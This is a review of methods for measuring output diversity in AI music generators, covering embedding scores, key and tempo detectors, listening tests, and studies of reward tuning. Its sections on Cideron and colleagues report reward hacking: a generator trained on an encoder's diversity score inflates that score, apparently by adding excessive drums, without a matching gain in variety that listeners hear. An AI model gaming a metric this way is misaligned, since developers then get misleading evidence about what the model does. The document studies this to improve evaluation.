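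Results on real music were less convincing. On pairs of cover versions, which usually share a melody, the melody network scored 63.4%, below both MERT (66.1%) and the rhythm network (69.9%). The melody network may have learned features specific to the artificially generated training clips. The rhythm network generalized better to real music, scoring 88.0% on recordings of ballroom dances compared with MERT's 78.0%.

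Even an encoder trained on human judgments may not transfer to other kinds of sound. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (2025) found that CDPAM, which was trained on human judgments of distorted speech, adapted poorly to musical timbre.

*Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (Vohra and Akama, 2026) compares general encoders with ones trained for musical similarity, using the judgments of listeners who heard a five-second excerpt and chose which of two others sounded more like it. On full mixes, CLAP, a general encoder, matched the majority's choice 71.9% of the time. On guitar parts it matched only 64.2% of the time, while an encoder trained for similarity and refined on human judgments reached 75.8%. On drums, CLAP was ahead, 78.5% to 70.5%. The similarity encoder was trained on the same collection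 of synthesised music that supplied the test, so its advantage on guitar may shrink on other recordings.

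## Counting keys, tempos and instruments instead of embeddings

Evaluators can also use software to detect properties of each clip, such as its key, tempo and instruments, and measure how much these vary across the set instead of comparing embeddings. Like embedding models, the detectors are usually trained networks, and they make mistakes. But a musician can check whether a clip is in G major, and the results show which aspect of the music has become less varied.

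Researchers often use these features to judge quality rather than diversity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Generative AI for Video-to-Music Generation* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including the average time between notes, and classes them as measures of fidelity. Measuring diversity requires the whole distribution of a feature's values, because the average, like an average quality score, doesn't show how much the outputs vary.

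### Measures for categories and numbers

Keys and instruments are categories. If $p_i$ is the share of a model's clips in key $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of human recordings in that key, two useful measures are

$$\text{effective number}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad \text{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

The effective number of keys measures the model's own spread. It equals the Vendi score when two clips count as identical if they share a key and as unrelated if they don't. The total variation (TV) distance is the share of clips that would have to change key for the two distributions to match. Here is an example with only four keys:

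| | C | G | D | A | Effective number | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human music | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.60 | 0 |
| Narrowed model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.89 | 0.4 |
| Reversed model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 3.60 | 0.4 |

The two models are equally far from human music, but only the narrowed one has lost variety. The reversed model has shifted towards keys that people use less often.

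As with the Vendi score, comparisons need sets of equal size. If all 24 major and minor keys are equally likely, 16 clips contain only about 12 different keys on average.

Tempo and loudness are numbers, so they need other measures. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance compares the share of clips below each value in the two sets and takes the largest gap. The interval-width ratio compares the width of a central range, such as the middle half of the clips:

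$$W(a,b)=\frac{Q_b(\text{model})-Q_a(\text{model})}{Q_b(\text{human})-Q_a(\text{human})}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the value below which a share $a$ of the clips fall, so $a=0.25$ and $b=0.75$ give the middle half. The tail-mass ratio covers the extremes. If 5% of human recordings and 2% of a model's clips are slower than 66 beats per minute, the ratio is 0.4.

Suppose human tempos are spread evenly from 60 to 180 beats per minute:

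| Model's tempos | KS distance | Width of middle half | Slowest 5% | Fastest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 150 (narrowed) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 to 210 (shifted) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The width ratio can distinguish lost variety from drift, but KS distance and TV distance can't. Tail mass is ambiguous if it is reported for only one end, because both models have lost the slowest tempos.

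### How MADlibs sampled three generators

Keating and colleagues applied these measures in MADlibs to find out what music a generator produces over a wide range of prompts. They tested MusicGen and two newer diffusion-based models, ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm. For each model they produced prompts in five ways:

- **Empty prompts:** the same blank text every time.
- **Keyword mixing:** one of four moods, one of four styles and one of four instruments, as in "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar".
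- **Caption templates:** real captions from the Song Describer collection, with the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by other musical words. They used the 500 most common templates.
- **Random grammar:** sequences of word types, drawn as often as they occur in the captions and then filled with musical words. Only this method gave 10,000 different prompts.
- **Grammatical roles:** 600 templates that also record where each word stands relative to the first noun or verb, which preserves more of the caption's structure.

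With 10,000 prompts per method, this makes 150,000 instrumental clips. Keating and colleagues also generated music from 1,106 unaltered Song Describer captions. For human music, they drew 10,000 tracks from MTG-Jamendo, an archive of about 55,000 freely licensed recordings. For some comparisons they used the roughly 700 Song Describer recordings, which come from the same archive.

### Which features varied less than in human music

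All three models favoured common keys such as C and G major, and ACE-Step hardly ever used some of the others, whatever the prompt. Piano, drums and bass guitar made up a larger share of the instruments in their output than in the Jamendo tracks. ACE-Step rarely produced synthesiser or electric guitar sounds, which were common in the output of the other two.

Generated tracks tended to have fewer instruments than the Song Describer recordings. Instrument counts as low as those in the bottom 5% of the recordings were more than 2.5 times as common in every model's output. Two of the models also produced too few tracks with very many instruments. These results indicate sparser arrangements as well as a narrower range.

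Keating and colleagues measured dynamics as the standard deviation of loudness across short windows of each track. This figure varied less between generated tracks than between Jamendo tracks for all three models and every prompt method. Recording levels may explain part of the gap, because doubling a track's amplitude also doubles this standard deviation. Recordings made at different levels would therefore vary more on this measure than tracks from a generator with a constant output level, even if the music rose and fell in the same way. Setting all the tracks to the same overall level first would remove this effect.

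Pitch content needs a similar distinction between variety inside a clip and variety across clips. Keating and colleagues added up the strength of each of the twelve pitch classes (the notes from C to B, regardless of octave) over a clip and computed

$$\text{chroma concentration}=1-\frac{H}{\log 12}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the twelve shares. The result is 0 for a clip that uses all twelve equally and 0.22 for one that uses only the seven notes of a major scale equally. DiffRhythm's clips had a distribution similar to Jamendo's. The values for ACE-Step and MusicGen were lower and closer together, so each clip spread its notes more evenly over the twelve pitch classes while the clips resembled each other more in this respect.

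Tempo was the clearest exception to the general narrowing. Its distribution was about as wide as in human music, and wider for MusicGen. Silence gave mixed results:

| | Tracks with any silence | Average longest silence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamendo | 7.2% | 135 ms |
| ACE-Step | 9.1% | 37 ms |
| DiffRhythm | 8.4% | 309 ms |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 0.35 ms |

The averages must include tracks without silence, since 0.35 milliseconds is far shorter than the 30-millisecond windows that Keating and colleagues used. Among tracks with some silence, the longest silence therefore averages about 1.9 seconds for Jamendo, 0.4 for ACE-Step and 3.7 for DiffRhythm. A silence of several seconds could be a dramatic pause or the result of a piece ending early, and the measure does not distinguish between the two.

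### How detector errors affect the counts

Keating and colleagues detected keys with a network from *S-KEY* (Kong, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025). Published scores for such detectors usually include partial credit for related keys. Noorzad (2026) describes the standard scheme in *Deployment-constrained key estimation with a DSP-guided transformer reranker*, which gives 1 point for the right key, 0.5 for a key a fifth away, 0.3 for the relative major or minor and 0.2 for the parallel major or minor. S-KEY's published score on a collection of 5,489 tracks is 73.2%. Noorzad tested two other detectors on part of that collection, and they scored about 74% but named the exact key for only 67% of tracks.

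Errors of this size can hide a severe lack of variety. Suppose a model always composes in C major and the detector is right two thirds of the time. The measured effective number of keys is then 3 instead of 1 if the errors fall equally on the four closest keys, and 5.4 if they fall equally on all 23 other keys.

Detector errors can also create a false difference between human and generated music. If the detector were right 80% of the time and its errors were spread over all other keys, the same C major music would have an effective number of 3.1 keys instead of 5.4. Human music could therefore look more varied than generated music only because the detector makes more mistakes on it.

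There is some sign of such a gap. In *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, Wang (2026) found that S-KEY identified the correct key for 51% of excerpts in one collection of human music and 66% of tracks in another. On generated clips, it matched the experts' judgment 80% of the time. The 80% figure excludes clips on which the experts had no clear majority, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Keating and colleagues estimated tempo with the beat tracker from *Beat this!* (Foscarin, Schlüter and Widmer, 2024). On a standard test collection, it scored 89.1 out of 100 for accuracy on beats but only 78.3 on downbeats, the first beats of bars. On a set of classical recordings, its downbeat score was 66.3. Keating and colleagues defined tempo as downbeats per minute, so MADlibs depends on the less accurate downbeat detection. They then kept only the remainder after dividing the tempo by 60.

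A track at 120 beats per minute with four beats to a bar has 30 downbeats per minute. If the tracker detects two beats to a bar, which Wang reports as an important type of error, it counts 60 downbeats, and the remainder after dividing by 60 is 0 instead of 30. Tracks at the same speed can therefore appear to have very different tempos. The remainder also places 59 and 61 downbeats per minute at opposite ends of the scale, as 59 and 1. For these reasons, the wide tempo distributions are weak evidence that the models vary tempo as much as musicians do.

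Clip length also affects the detectors. Keating and colleagues assigned each clip the most common key detected across overlapping 30-second windows. A 90-second clip has several windows, so an occasional error usually doesn't change the result. MusicGen's 30-second clips have only one window, so detection errors may make its keys look more varied.

Counting keys, tempos and instruments separately would miss some repetition even with perfect detectors. A model that played one melody in every key, at many tempos and on many instruments could match human music on every histogram. Average piano rolls, which a later section covers, can reveal some repetition of this kind.

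### Does the prompt matter less than the model?

Keating and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects the music more than the prompt does. For each feature, they measured the KS or TV distance between each pair of models with the prompt method fixed, then between each pair of prompt methods with the model fixed. If the ratio of the second distance to the first is below 1, changing the prompt method made less difference than changing the model.

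| Distances compared | Without empty prompts | With empty prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Largest | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The figures are medians over the features. Changing the prompt method typically had a quarter to a third of the effect of changing the model. The largest effects of the two kinds of change were much closer in size, especially with empty prompts, to which MusicGen responded very differently. The ratios are probably somewhat low, because MusicGen's shorter clips could account for part of its distance from the other two models.

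A more basic problem is that each distribution combines 10,000 prompts. Suppose a model always plays in the key that the prompt names, and two prompt methods name all 24 keys equally often but in different words. The distance between the two key distributions would be 0, even though the prompt completely determines the key. A small distance therefore shows that the two methods produce a similar overall mix of music, but individual prompts may still have a large effect.

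Wang measured that effect directly by generating clips with the same seed and description, changing only whether the input named a key and which one. When the input named no key, 5.5% of ACE-Step's clips were in the target key, compared with 66.7% when it named the target. The share rose from 2.9% to 67.4% for Stable Audio 3, but only from 2.9% to 5.5% for LeVo2.

The results for single keys help interpret ACE-Step's missing keys in MADlibs. None of 16 clips was in D minor when the input named no key, but 15 of 16 were when Wang requested it. The detector can evidently recognise D minor and the model can produce it, so its absence reflects the model's default behaviour. Other gaps may be real limits, since requests for A-flat minor succeeded once in 16 attempts and requests for F major twice.

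However, Wang entered the key in a separate ACE-Step field, whereas MADlibs used ordinary text, and this difference can affect the results. In a smaller test on the number of beats in a bar, the share of clips with four beats was 37.5 percentage points higher when the field was set to four than when it was set to three. With text alone, the difference was 12.5 or 6.3 points, depending on the wording. Keating and colleagues may therefore be right that written prompts give ACE-Step users limited control over some features.

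Asking for a feature can make it less common. Stable Audio 3 produced four-beat bars in 96.9% of clips when the prompt didn't mention them, but in only 56.3% when it specified 4/4 time.

The artificial prompts are another reason for caution. Keating and colleagues describe their methods as diagnostic and don't claim that the prompts represent real use. Some random word combinations make little sense, and a model might respond to them with its default style, which would make the prompt methods look more alike. Prompts from actual users would show what people typically get. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes a large collection of prompts, tags and lyrics from Suno and Udio that could be used for this.

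### CLAP distances and prompt match

Keating and colleagues supplemented the feature counts with embeddings, which can register combinations of features that separate counts miss. They computed the average cosine distance between CLAP embeddings and, for generated clips, the similarity to the prompt:

| | Average distance between clips | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human music (Song Describer) | 0.61 | – |
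| DiffRhythm | 0.52 | 0.216 |
| MusicGen | 0.42 | 0.163 |
| ACE-Step | 0.33 | 0.245 |

ACE-Step's clips have 54% of the spread of the human recordings. It is also the newest of the three models and follows its prompts best, which Keating and colleagues call a troubling trend. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the other two don't fit it, since MusicGen follows its prompts worst but is less varied than DiffRhythm.

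The gap in diversity between generated and human music is probably real but smaller than measured. The figures for generated music combine the prompt methods, one of which offered only four styles and four instruments. Musicians working from those prompts would also produce a narrower range of music than 700 unrelated recordings. The generated clips were all instrumental, while some human recordings have vocals. Keating and colleagues removed the "vocals" label from the instrument counts, but the voices still affect the embeddings. CLAP also has limitations, such as its weaker response to melody, so the ranking of the models could change with another encoder.

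The choice of archive could shift the results in either direction. Keating and colleagues argue that Jamendo makes their comparison conservative, because commercial music probably varies more than freely licensed music. They didn't test this, and it may not hold for every feature. For example, commercial producers often even out the loudness of their recordings, so a commercial reference set might vary less in dynamics than Jamendo.

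### Why preference tuning can't be singled out

MADlibs compares finished models with each other and with human music, but it doesn't compare versions of the same model before and after preference tuning, so its results can't show that tuning caused the narrowness. MusicGen's developers released it without preference tuning, yet its clips have only about 69% of the human spread in CLAP's embedding space, which suggests that other causes can be enough. Classifier-free guidance, which is on by default, and the training data may each account for some of the gap.

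One possible explanation for ACE-Step's low diversity is its planning step. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song et al., 2026) describes a language model that writes a plan, including the key and tempo, and a diffusion model that turns the plan into sound. If the language model usually chooses D major, the finished music will usually be in D major, however flexible the diffusion model is.

Several stages of the training could also have reduced variety. Gong and colleagues began with 20 million examples and finished the ordinary training on 2 million that scored highly on automatic rewards. They describe this stage as a shift in objective from diversity towards a closer match between instructions and output, although they selected the examples by category to avoid favouring dominant musical forms. They then distilled the model from 50 generation steps to 8.

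Gong and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning, but their rewards came from the model's internal signals, such as how well the lyrics lined up with the audio, rather than from human preferences. One reward penalises generic descriptions, which might even protect variety.

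## Do diversity scores agree with listeners?

Embedding distances and feature counts are useful only if they track differences people can hear. Checking this requires listeners to judge variety, but in most listening tests they judge something else. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) describes the usual designs, in which people compare samples or rate them on set criteria such as quality.

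In the listening test in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026), people heard two clips for each of 40 captions and chose the one they preferred. One clip came from ACE-Step before reward tuning and the other from the tuned version, with the same seed. Like the MusicRL listening test, this test can't show whether a single model's clips differ from each other.

### How listeners can judge variety

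A simple remedy is to play two clips from each model, all four made from the same prompt, and ask which pair differs more. If one model wins $W$ comparisons, loses $L$ and ties $T$, its win rate is

$$\frac{W+T/2}{W+L+T}$$

This design has the same weakness as average pairwise distance. Suppose model A has 100 equally likely clips for a prompt and model B has 10, all equally far apart. Two random clips from A differ 99% of the time and two from B differ 90% of the time, so most comparisons are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's expected win rate is only 54.5%, although it has ten times as many clips.

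Longer sequences make repetition easier to notice, since 20 clips from model B must include at least ten repeats. Choi, Im and colleagues (2023), in *Foley Sound Synthesis at the DCASE 2023 Challenge*, call diversity a "set-based" quality for this reason and had raters listen to 20 sounds in a row. But listeners then have to remember the early clips while they hear the later ones.

In some listening tests, "diversity" means variety within a single piece. *Byte Pair Encoding for Symbolic Music* (2023) asked people to choose the track with the most varied correct melodies, rather than one that repeats note patterns. *Does Notation Matter?* (2026) also reports a diversity rating, but its listeners heard only one 12-bar continuation from each model at a time. Neither test can show whether a model repeats itself from one output to the next.

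### Five versions of one generator

The 2024 Google DeepMind study by Cideron and colleagues provides the most detailed comparison of a diversity score with listeners' judgments. They trained a generator to imitate guidance and rewarded it for producing varied clips.

To train the encoder, they used sets of three four-second excerpts: an anchor $a$, another excerpt $p$ from the same recording, and an excerpt $n$ from a different one. With $d$ for the distance between embeddings, the standard loss for such triplets is

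$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

The loss is zero when the excerpt from the other recording is further from the anchor than the excerpt from the same recording by at least the margin $m$. The trained encoder has 25 million parameters and outputs 192 numbers. It was trained without human judgments of similarity.

Cideron and colleagues then trained the generator to maximise

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{guided}})\;+\;b\,\big(1-\cos(z,z')\big)$$

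averaged over prompts and generated clips. The first term makes the student imitate, without guidance, the token probabilities that the starting model produces with guidance. The second term is the cosine distance between two clips for the same prompt, and $b$ sets how much it counts. Generating two clips per prompt worked better than four or eight when the total number of clips in each training step stayed the same.

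Listeners compared five versions of the generator:

- **Unguided:** the starting model without guidance.
- **Guided:** the same model with a guidance scale of 3.
- **Distilled:** a student that only imitates the guided model ($b=0$).
- **Rewarded:** a student with a strong diversity reward ($b=15$).
- **Merged:** a model whose weights are the average of the distilled and rewarded models' weights.

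The starting model, which Cideron and colleagues call "base", was the version of MusicRL already tuned with reinforcement learning for text match and sound quality. The study therefore measures the effects of guidance and the diversity reward, but it can't show how much variety the earlier tuning had removed.

For diversity, three raters judged each of 50 prompts, giving 150 comparisons for each pair of models. In a separate test on about 100 prompts, raters scored single clips for sound quality, match to the text and musicality. The table shows the automatic scores for eight clips per prompt and each model's win rates against the unguided model.

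| Model | Average distance | Vendi score | Wins on diversity | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.46 | 2.40 | – | – |
| Guided | 0.32 | 1.93 | 22% | 68% |
| Distilled | 0.32 | 1.95 | 19% | 66% |
| Rewarded | 0.60 | 2.91 | 50% | 58% |
| Merged | 0.44 | 2.35 | 28% | 72% |

The average distances appear to include each clip's zero distance from itself. Excluding those zeros raises the averages by a factor of 8/7, to 0.53 for the unguided model and 0.37 for the guided one, close to the values Cideron and colleagues report elsewhere in the study.

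### What guidance did to variety

Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 7 cut the average distance from about 0.5 to 0.3. Quality peaked at a scale of 3, so guidance above that reduced variety without improving quality.

The diversity score agrees with listeners for the three models that had no diversity reward. Listeners judged the unguided model more varied than the guided one in 107 comparisons and less varied in 23, with 20 ties, for a win rate of 78%. On the prompt "Rock song.", the guitars in the guided clips tended to sound very similar. The distilled model lost its variety within 1,000 training steps, and listeners found it about as varied as the guided model it imitated.

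Cideron and colleagues attribute the narrowing to closer adherence to the prompt, but their results don't quite fit that explanation. For the second prediction, they replaced the prompt with the text "Bad audio quality." instead of deleting it, so guidance pushed the clips away from poor sound. The clips then matched the prompt less closely, as measured by MuLan, an encoder for music and text, but still became more alike. They may have converged on a polished sound that fits many prompts.

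### When the score becomes the target

The rewarded model's average distance is 0.14 higher than the unguided model's. The unguided and guided models also differ by 0.14, and listeners favoured the more varied of those two 78% of the time. But they rated the rewarded and unguided models as equal, with 57 wins to 56 and 37 ties. If the ratings are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the win rate is roughly 43% to 57%, so the test could have missed a small difference but not one as large as the effect of guidance.

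The merged model is evidence against one possible explanation, that two clips that already sound unrelated can't sound any more different. Its distance score is almost the same as the unguided model's, yet listeners found the unguided model more varied 72% of the time. Applying the Bradley-Terry model to all ten win rates puts the merged model about a fifth of the way from the guided model to the unguided one, while the distance score puts it 86% of the way. The two scales needn't be proportional, but the discrepancy is large, and half of the merged model's weights came from training on the distance score.

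Cideron and colleagues interpret the mismatch as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Their main clue is that some of the models trained for diversity added excessive drums. Prompts such as "Opera singer" and "Male choir harmony" could produce unexpected instruments, including drums. If the encoder gives percussion a lot of weight, adding drums to only one of two clips, or varying the drum pattern, moves their embeddings apart even if the singing stays much the same. They suggest making the encoder less sensitive to drums or training it on human ratings of similarity, but they didn't test either remedy.

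Listeners found the rewarded model more varied than the distilled one in 79% of comparisons, so the reward did restore audible variety. However, the score overestimated how much variety the reward had added. Scores from the same encoder matched listeners' judgments of the models that hadn't trained on it, but overstated the variety of both models that had.

The Vendi score wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Cideron and colleagues computed it from the same embeddings and it also ranked the rewarded model first. Generators trained directly on the Vendi score, covered in the next section, need the same outside check. Modrzejewski and colleagues give similar advice about quality. Developers who train a model against a learned judge should also report a human test on the same clips.

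### Averaging weights to trade quality for variety

The merged model comes from a simple formula. If $\theta_q$ holds the weights of the distilled model and $\theta_d$ those of the rewarded model,

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_q+\lambda\,\theta_d$$

Averaging the two students' weights works because both started from the same model. With unrelated networks, the averaged model is usually useless. Developers can choose $\lambda$ after training, much as they would choose a guidance scale, without having to make two predictions for every token.

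As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, the diversity score increased almost linearly, while the automatic quality score stayed above a straight line between its values at the two endpoints. Merging also gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than training with an intermediate diversity weight. An equal average of four students, with $b$ set to 0, 5, 10 and 15, did slightly better still.

The listening test supports a more modest version of this result. The merged model won 57% of comparisons with the guided model on diversity and 51% on quality. Merging therefore recovered some variety with no apparent loss of quality, but most of the variety that guidance had removed was still missing. The diversity advantage is also less certain than the study's other main results. Its p-values are about 0.02, compared with less than one in a billion for the comparison between the unguided and guided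 models.

It is unclear whether the added variety came from a weaker match to the prompt. MuLan scores for text match fell as the diversity weight rose, but CLAP scores were 0.52 or 0.53 for all five models. Scores from a model of user preferences also stayed nearly constant. The listeners' quality ratings can't settle this because they combine text match with sound and musicality. FAD doesn't help either, since the unguided model had a better FAD than the guided one, while raters preferred the guided one on quality.

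### Why entropy per token failed

For generators that build clips from tokens, evaluators can estimate diversity without an encoder by averaging the entropy of the next-token probabilities over all steps. This entropy per token is a common stand-in for diversity in language models.

Guidance lowered entropy, the embedding score and the listeners' diversity ratings. The rewarded model's entropy was as low as the guided model's, but listeners found the rewarded model more varied, with a win rate of 73%. Cideron and colleagues suspect that diversity in creative work has to be judged over a whole output instead of token by token.

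Average entropy per token can differ greatly from the diversity listeners hear. Suppose a model chooses one of eight melodies with equal probability at its first step and then plays it without further randomness. Over 1,500 steps, its average entropy is $\log 8/1500$, or 0.0014. A second model always plays the same melody but chooses at every step among eight equally likely tokens that differ only in faint hiss. Its average entropy is $\log 8$, or 2.08, although a listener would hear the same music every time.

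### Tests with other generators

Most other listening tests cover sound effects or short loops. In *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training*, a team largely from Stability AI had 14 people rate the diversity of four systems from 1 (identical) to 5 (diverse). The prompts included "latin funk drumset 115 BPM" and "water". Two of the systems were fast versions of the same pretrained model, one made with the team's adversarial method and the other with Presto distillation.

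| System | CLAP distance within prompts | Listeners' rating | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial version | 0.41 | 4.4 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.35 | 4.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Pretrained model | 0.34 | 3.1 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Presto version | 0.26 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The within-prompt distance ranks the systems in the same order as the listeners do. Recall and coverage, which don't measure variety within a prompt, rank them differently.

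The sizes of the differences match less well. Stable Audio Open and the pretrained model differ by 0.01 in distance but by 0.9 points in the ratings, while the pretrained model and the Presto version differ by 0.08 in distance but by only 0.4 points in the ratings. The prompts may explain some of this, since the researchers computed the distances on captions of everyday sounds but chose other prompts for the listeners.

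Removing the part of training that enforces text match raised the adversarial version's distance from 0.41 to 0.57 and lowered its match to the text from 0.27 to 0.20. Listeners didn't rate the resulting model, so it is unclear whether they would have called it more diverse.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *DiveSound*, also found that a diversity score ranked systems in the same order as listeners did. They trained three sound generators, one guided by a class label alone, one by a label and text, and one by a label and an image. Ten listeners heard 30-second strings of clips from one system at a time and rated their diversity from 1 to 5. The ratings were 3.06, 3.40 and 3.77 respectively, compared with 4.07 for real recordings. A distance score from another audio encoder gave the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six with three systems. Naturalness ratings also rose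 in that order, though only from 3.43 to 3.53.

In the DCASE challenge, diversity ratings were even harder to separate from other qualities. Four organisers, who didn't know which system they were hearing, rated the diversity of the strings of 20 sounds from 0 to 10. Across the finalists, average diversity ratings correlated at 0.70 with how well the sounds fitted their category. Better systems may really have been more varied, or raters may have given less credit for variety among poor sounds.

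The way sounds were selected could also have kept raters from hearing repetition. Choi and colleagues sorted each system's sounds into 20 clusters and played raters the most central sound from each. If a system had made 81 copies of one dog bark and 19 other barks, this method could have picked 20 different barks. A random sample of 20 would have contained about 16 copies of the same bark.

*SAGE-Music* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which covers music written as notes instead of audio, reports listener ratings of diversity but no automatic score to compare them with, so it doesn't show whether any diversity measure works. Six annotators listened to eight to ten outputs from each of four models, all generated without a prompt, and rated each model from 1 to 5, with 5 reserved for a broad range of genres. One model was trained only on classical piano, so its low rating partly reflects its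 training data.

This leaves three studies that compare an automatic diversity score with listeners' judgments of variety. They cover 12 systems in total, and only the five versions tested by Cideron and colleagues are text-to-music models. None of the three compares a generator's variety before and after preference tuning.

### What people hear as similar

Research on musical similarity offers indirect evidence, since a varied set is one whose members don't sound alike. It also suggests a limit on how well any score can match listeners, because listeners often disagree with each other. In *Disentangled Multidimensional Metric Learning for Music Similarity* (2020), 5 to 12 people judged each of 4,000 triplets, choosing which of two tracks sounded more like a third. Only 879 triplets (22%) reached at least 90% agreement. Even on these, a trained similarity model retested in *Music Similarity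 Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* (2026) disagreed with the listeners' choice about a fifth of the time.

Listeners may agree more when asked about one aspect of the music at a time. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 83 people with musical expertise compare excerpts separately for melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre. Agreement was highest for melody, at 82%, and lowest for harmony, at 75%. Most of the human-made examples were covers or suspected plagiarism, so they contained strong similarities. Listeners would probably disagree more about two unrelated clips.

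No automatic measure in that study matched the listeners' judgments on every aspect. CLAP similarity tracked them on rhythm, timbre and voice, while a method designed to find cover songs did best on melody and harmony. This fits the earlier evidence that CLAP responds less reliably to melody.

Agreement was close to chance on excerpts generated by Stable Audio Open, and listeners answered "neither" 52% to 64% of the time. Batlle-Roca and colleagues attribute this to artefacts from the way they made the clips, because generated songs from media reports about plagiarism gave results similar to those for human music. Such artefacts could also make listeners' answers in a diversity test too inconsistent to check a score against.

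Melody may matter more to listeners than it does in these encoders' scores. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Close to the Theme?*, asked people how similar generated game music sounded to the passage it was meant to continue. Across 60 clips, the ratings correlated at 0.62 with melodic overlap, the share of short melodic patterns found in both passages. The correlations were 0.27 for pitch content, 0.23 for rhythm and 0.14 for note length.

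Luo and colleagues chose these measures after seeing the ratings and treat the analysis as exploratory. They also worked from piano scores, so differences between instruments could hardly affect the ratings. By contrast, an older study they cite found that listeners' ratings of piano extracts followed dynamics, texture and melodic contour more than shared motifs or harmony. If melody does matter most to listeners, a generator that plays one tune on many instruments would sound more repetitive than its CLAP distances suggest.

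## Diversity measured before and after reward and preference tuning

The most direct way to find out whether tuning makes a generator's outputs less varied is to compare them before and after. Three studies from 2025 did this for music. Bai and colleagues tuned a text-to-music model with 20 different rewards and calculated the Vendi score after each. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, tuned a model that writes piano music. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, tuned a model that plays chords along with a live melody. All three found that tuning can reduce variety, but the measured loss ranged from nothing to more than half, depending on the reward, the training method and the baseline.

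### How DRAGON rewards a set of clips

Most tuning methods need a score for each clip, but the Vendi score applies to a whole set, so Bai and colleagues needed a way to identify which clips contribute to it. At each training step, their method, DRAGON, generates two clips for each of 40 prompts and divides them into two sets, each with one clip per prompt. The set with the better score becomes the positive set and the other the negative set. DRAGON then goes through the prompts one at a time, swapping the two clips for that prompt between the sets and keeping each swap only if it improves the positive set's score.

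Here is an example with three prompts. Clips with the same instrument are identical, and clips with different instruments are unrelated.

| | Positive set at the start | Negative set at the start | Positive set at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | guitar | piano | piano |
| Prompt 2 | guitar | piano | guitar |
| Prompt 3 | techno | piano | techno |
| Vendi score | 1.89 | 1 | 3 |

The swap for prompt 1 raises the positive set's score from 1.89 to 3, so it is kept. Either of the other two swaps would return the score to 1.89. Training then makes the clips in the positive set more probable and those in the negative set less probable. The generator therefore learns to favour piano for prompt 1 and guitar for prompt 2, although the same two clips were available for both prompts.

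Bai and colleagues trained with either DPO or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a related loss that doesn't require pairs. When a reward scores one clip at a time, no swapping is needed, and the better clip of each pair goes into the positive set.

Because each set contains one clip per prompt, the Vendi reward encourages pooled diversity and doesn't penalise repetition within a prompt.

### Most per-clip rewards lowered the Vendi score

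Bai and colleagues' generator makes 32-second instrumental clips. They evaluated every version on the same 2,185 prompts, with one clip per prompt and the same starting noise across versions for each prompt, and computed the Vendi score from CLAP embeddings. Their aesthetics reward is a network they trained on 2,301 ratings from 63 people, so it is the closest of their rewards to human preference. In the table, the aesthetics win rate is the share of prompts for which this network scored a version's clip above the untuned model's.

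| Reward | Vendi score | Change | Aesthetics win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 12.23 | – | – |
| None, with 10 sampling steps instead of 40 | 8.70 | −29% | 14% |
| Aesthetics, with KTO | 10.78 | −12% | 85% |
| Aesthetics, with DPO | 9.65 | −21% | 89% |
| CLAP similarity to the prompt | 9.51 | −22% | 69% |
| Per-song FAD, average of eight versions | 9.99 | −18% | 60% |
| Whole-set FAD, average of eight versions | 12.01 | −2% | 54% |
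| Vendi score | 17.23 | +41% | 21% |
| Vendi score or aesthetics, chosen at random each step | 13.62 | +11% | 52% |

The eight versions of each FAD reward differ in their encoder and reference set. Bai and colleagues report average losses of 17.7% for per-song FAD and 3.2% for whole-set FAD in their text, but these figures differ slightly from the averages of their tabulated scores.

Nine of the ten rewards that score one clip at a time lowered the Vendi score, but only four of the eight that compare a whole set with a reference did. A possible reason, based on how the rewards are defined, is that making every clip typical improves per-song FAD but worsens the covariance term of whole-set FAD.

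Another possible explanation is that whole-set FAD changed the model less. It is a noisier training signal, and on average it improved the aesthetics score less. But two runs suggest that this doesn't fully explain the difference in diversity, because they improved about equally on automatic scores and only one lost variety. In the first, Bai and colleagues used CLAP to compute whole-set FAD against the captions of the training music instead of the recordings. This run beat the untuned model on aesthetics for 68.8% of prompts and on text match for 59.5%. The second run, which rewarded CLAP similarity to the prompt, had win rates of 68.7% and 60.1%. The Vendi score rose by 2% in the first run and fell by 22% in the second.

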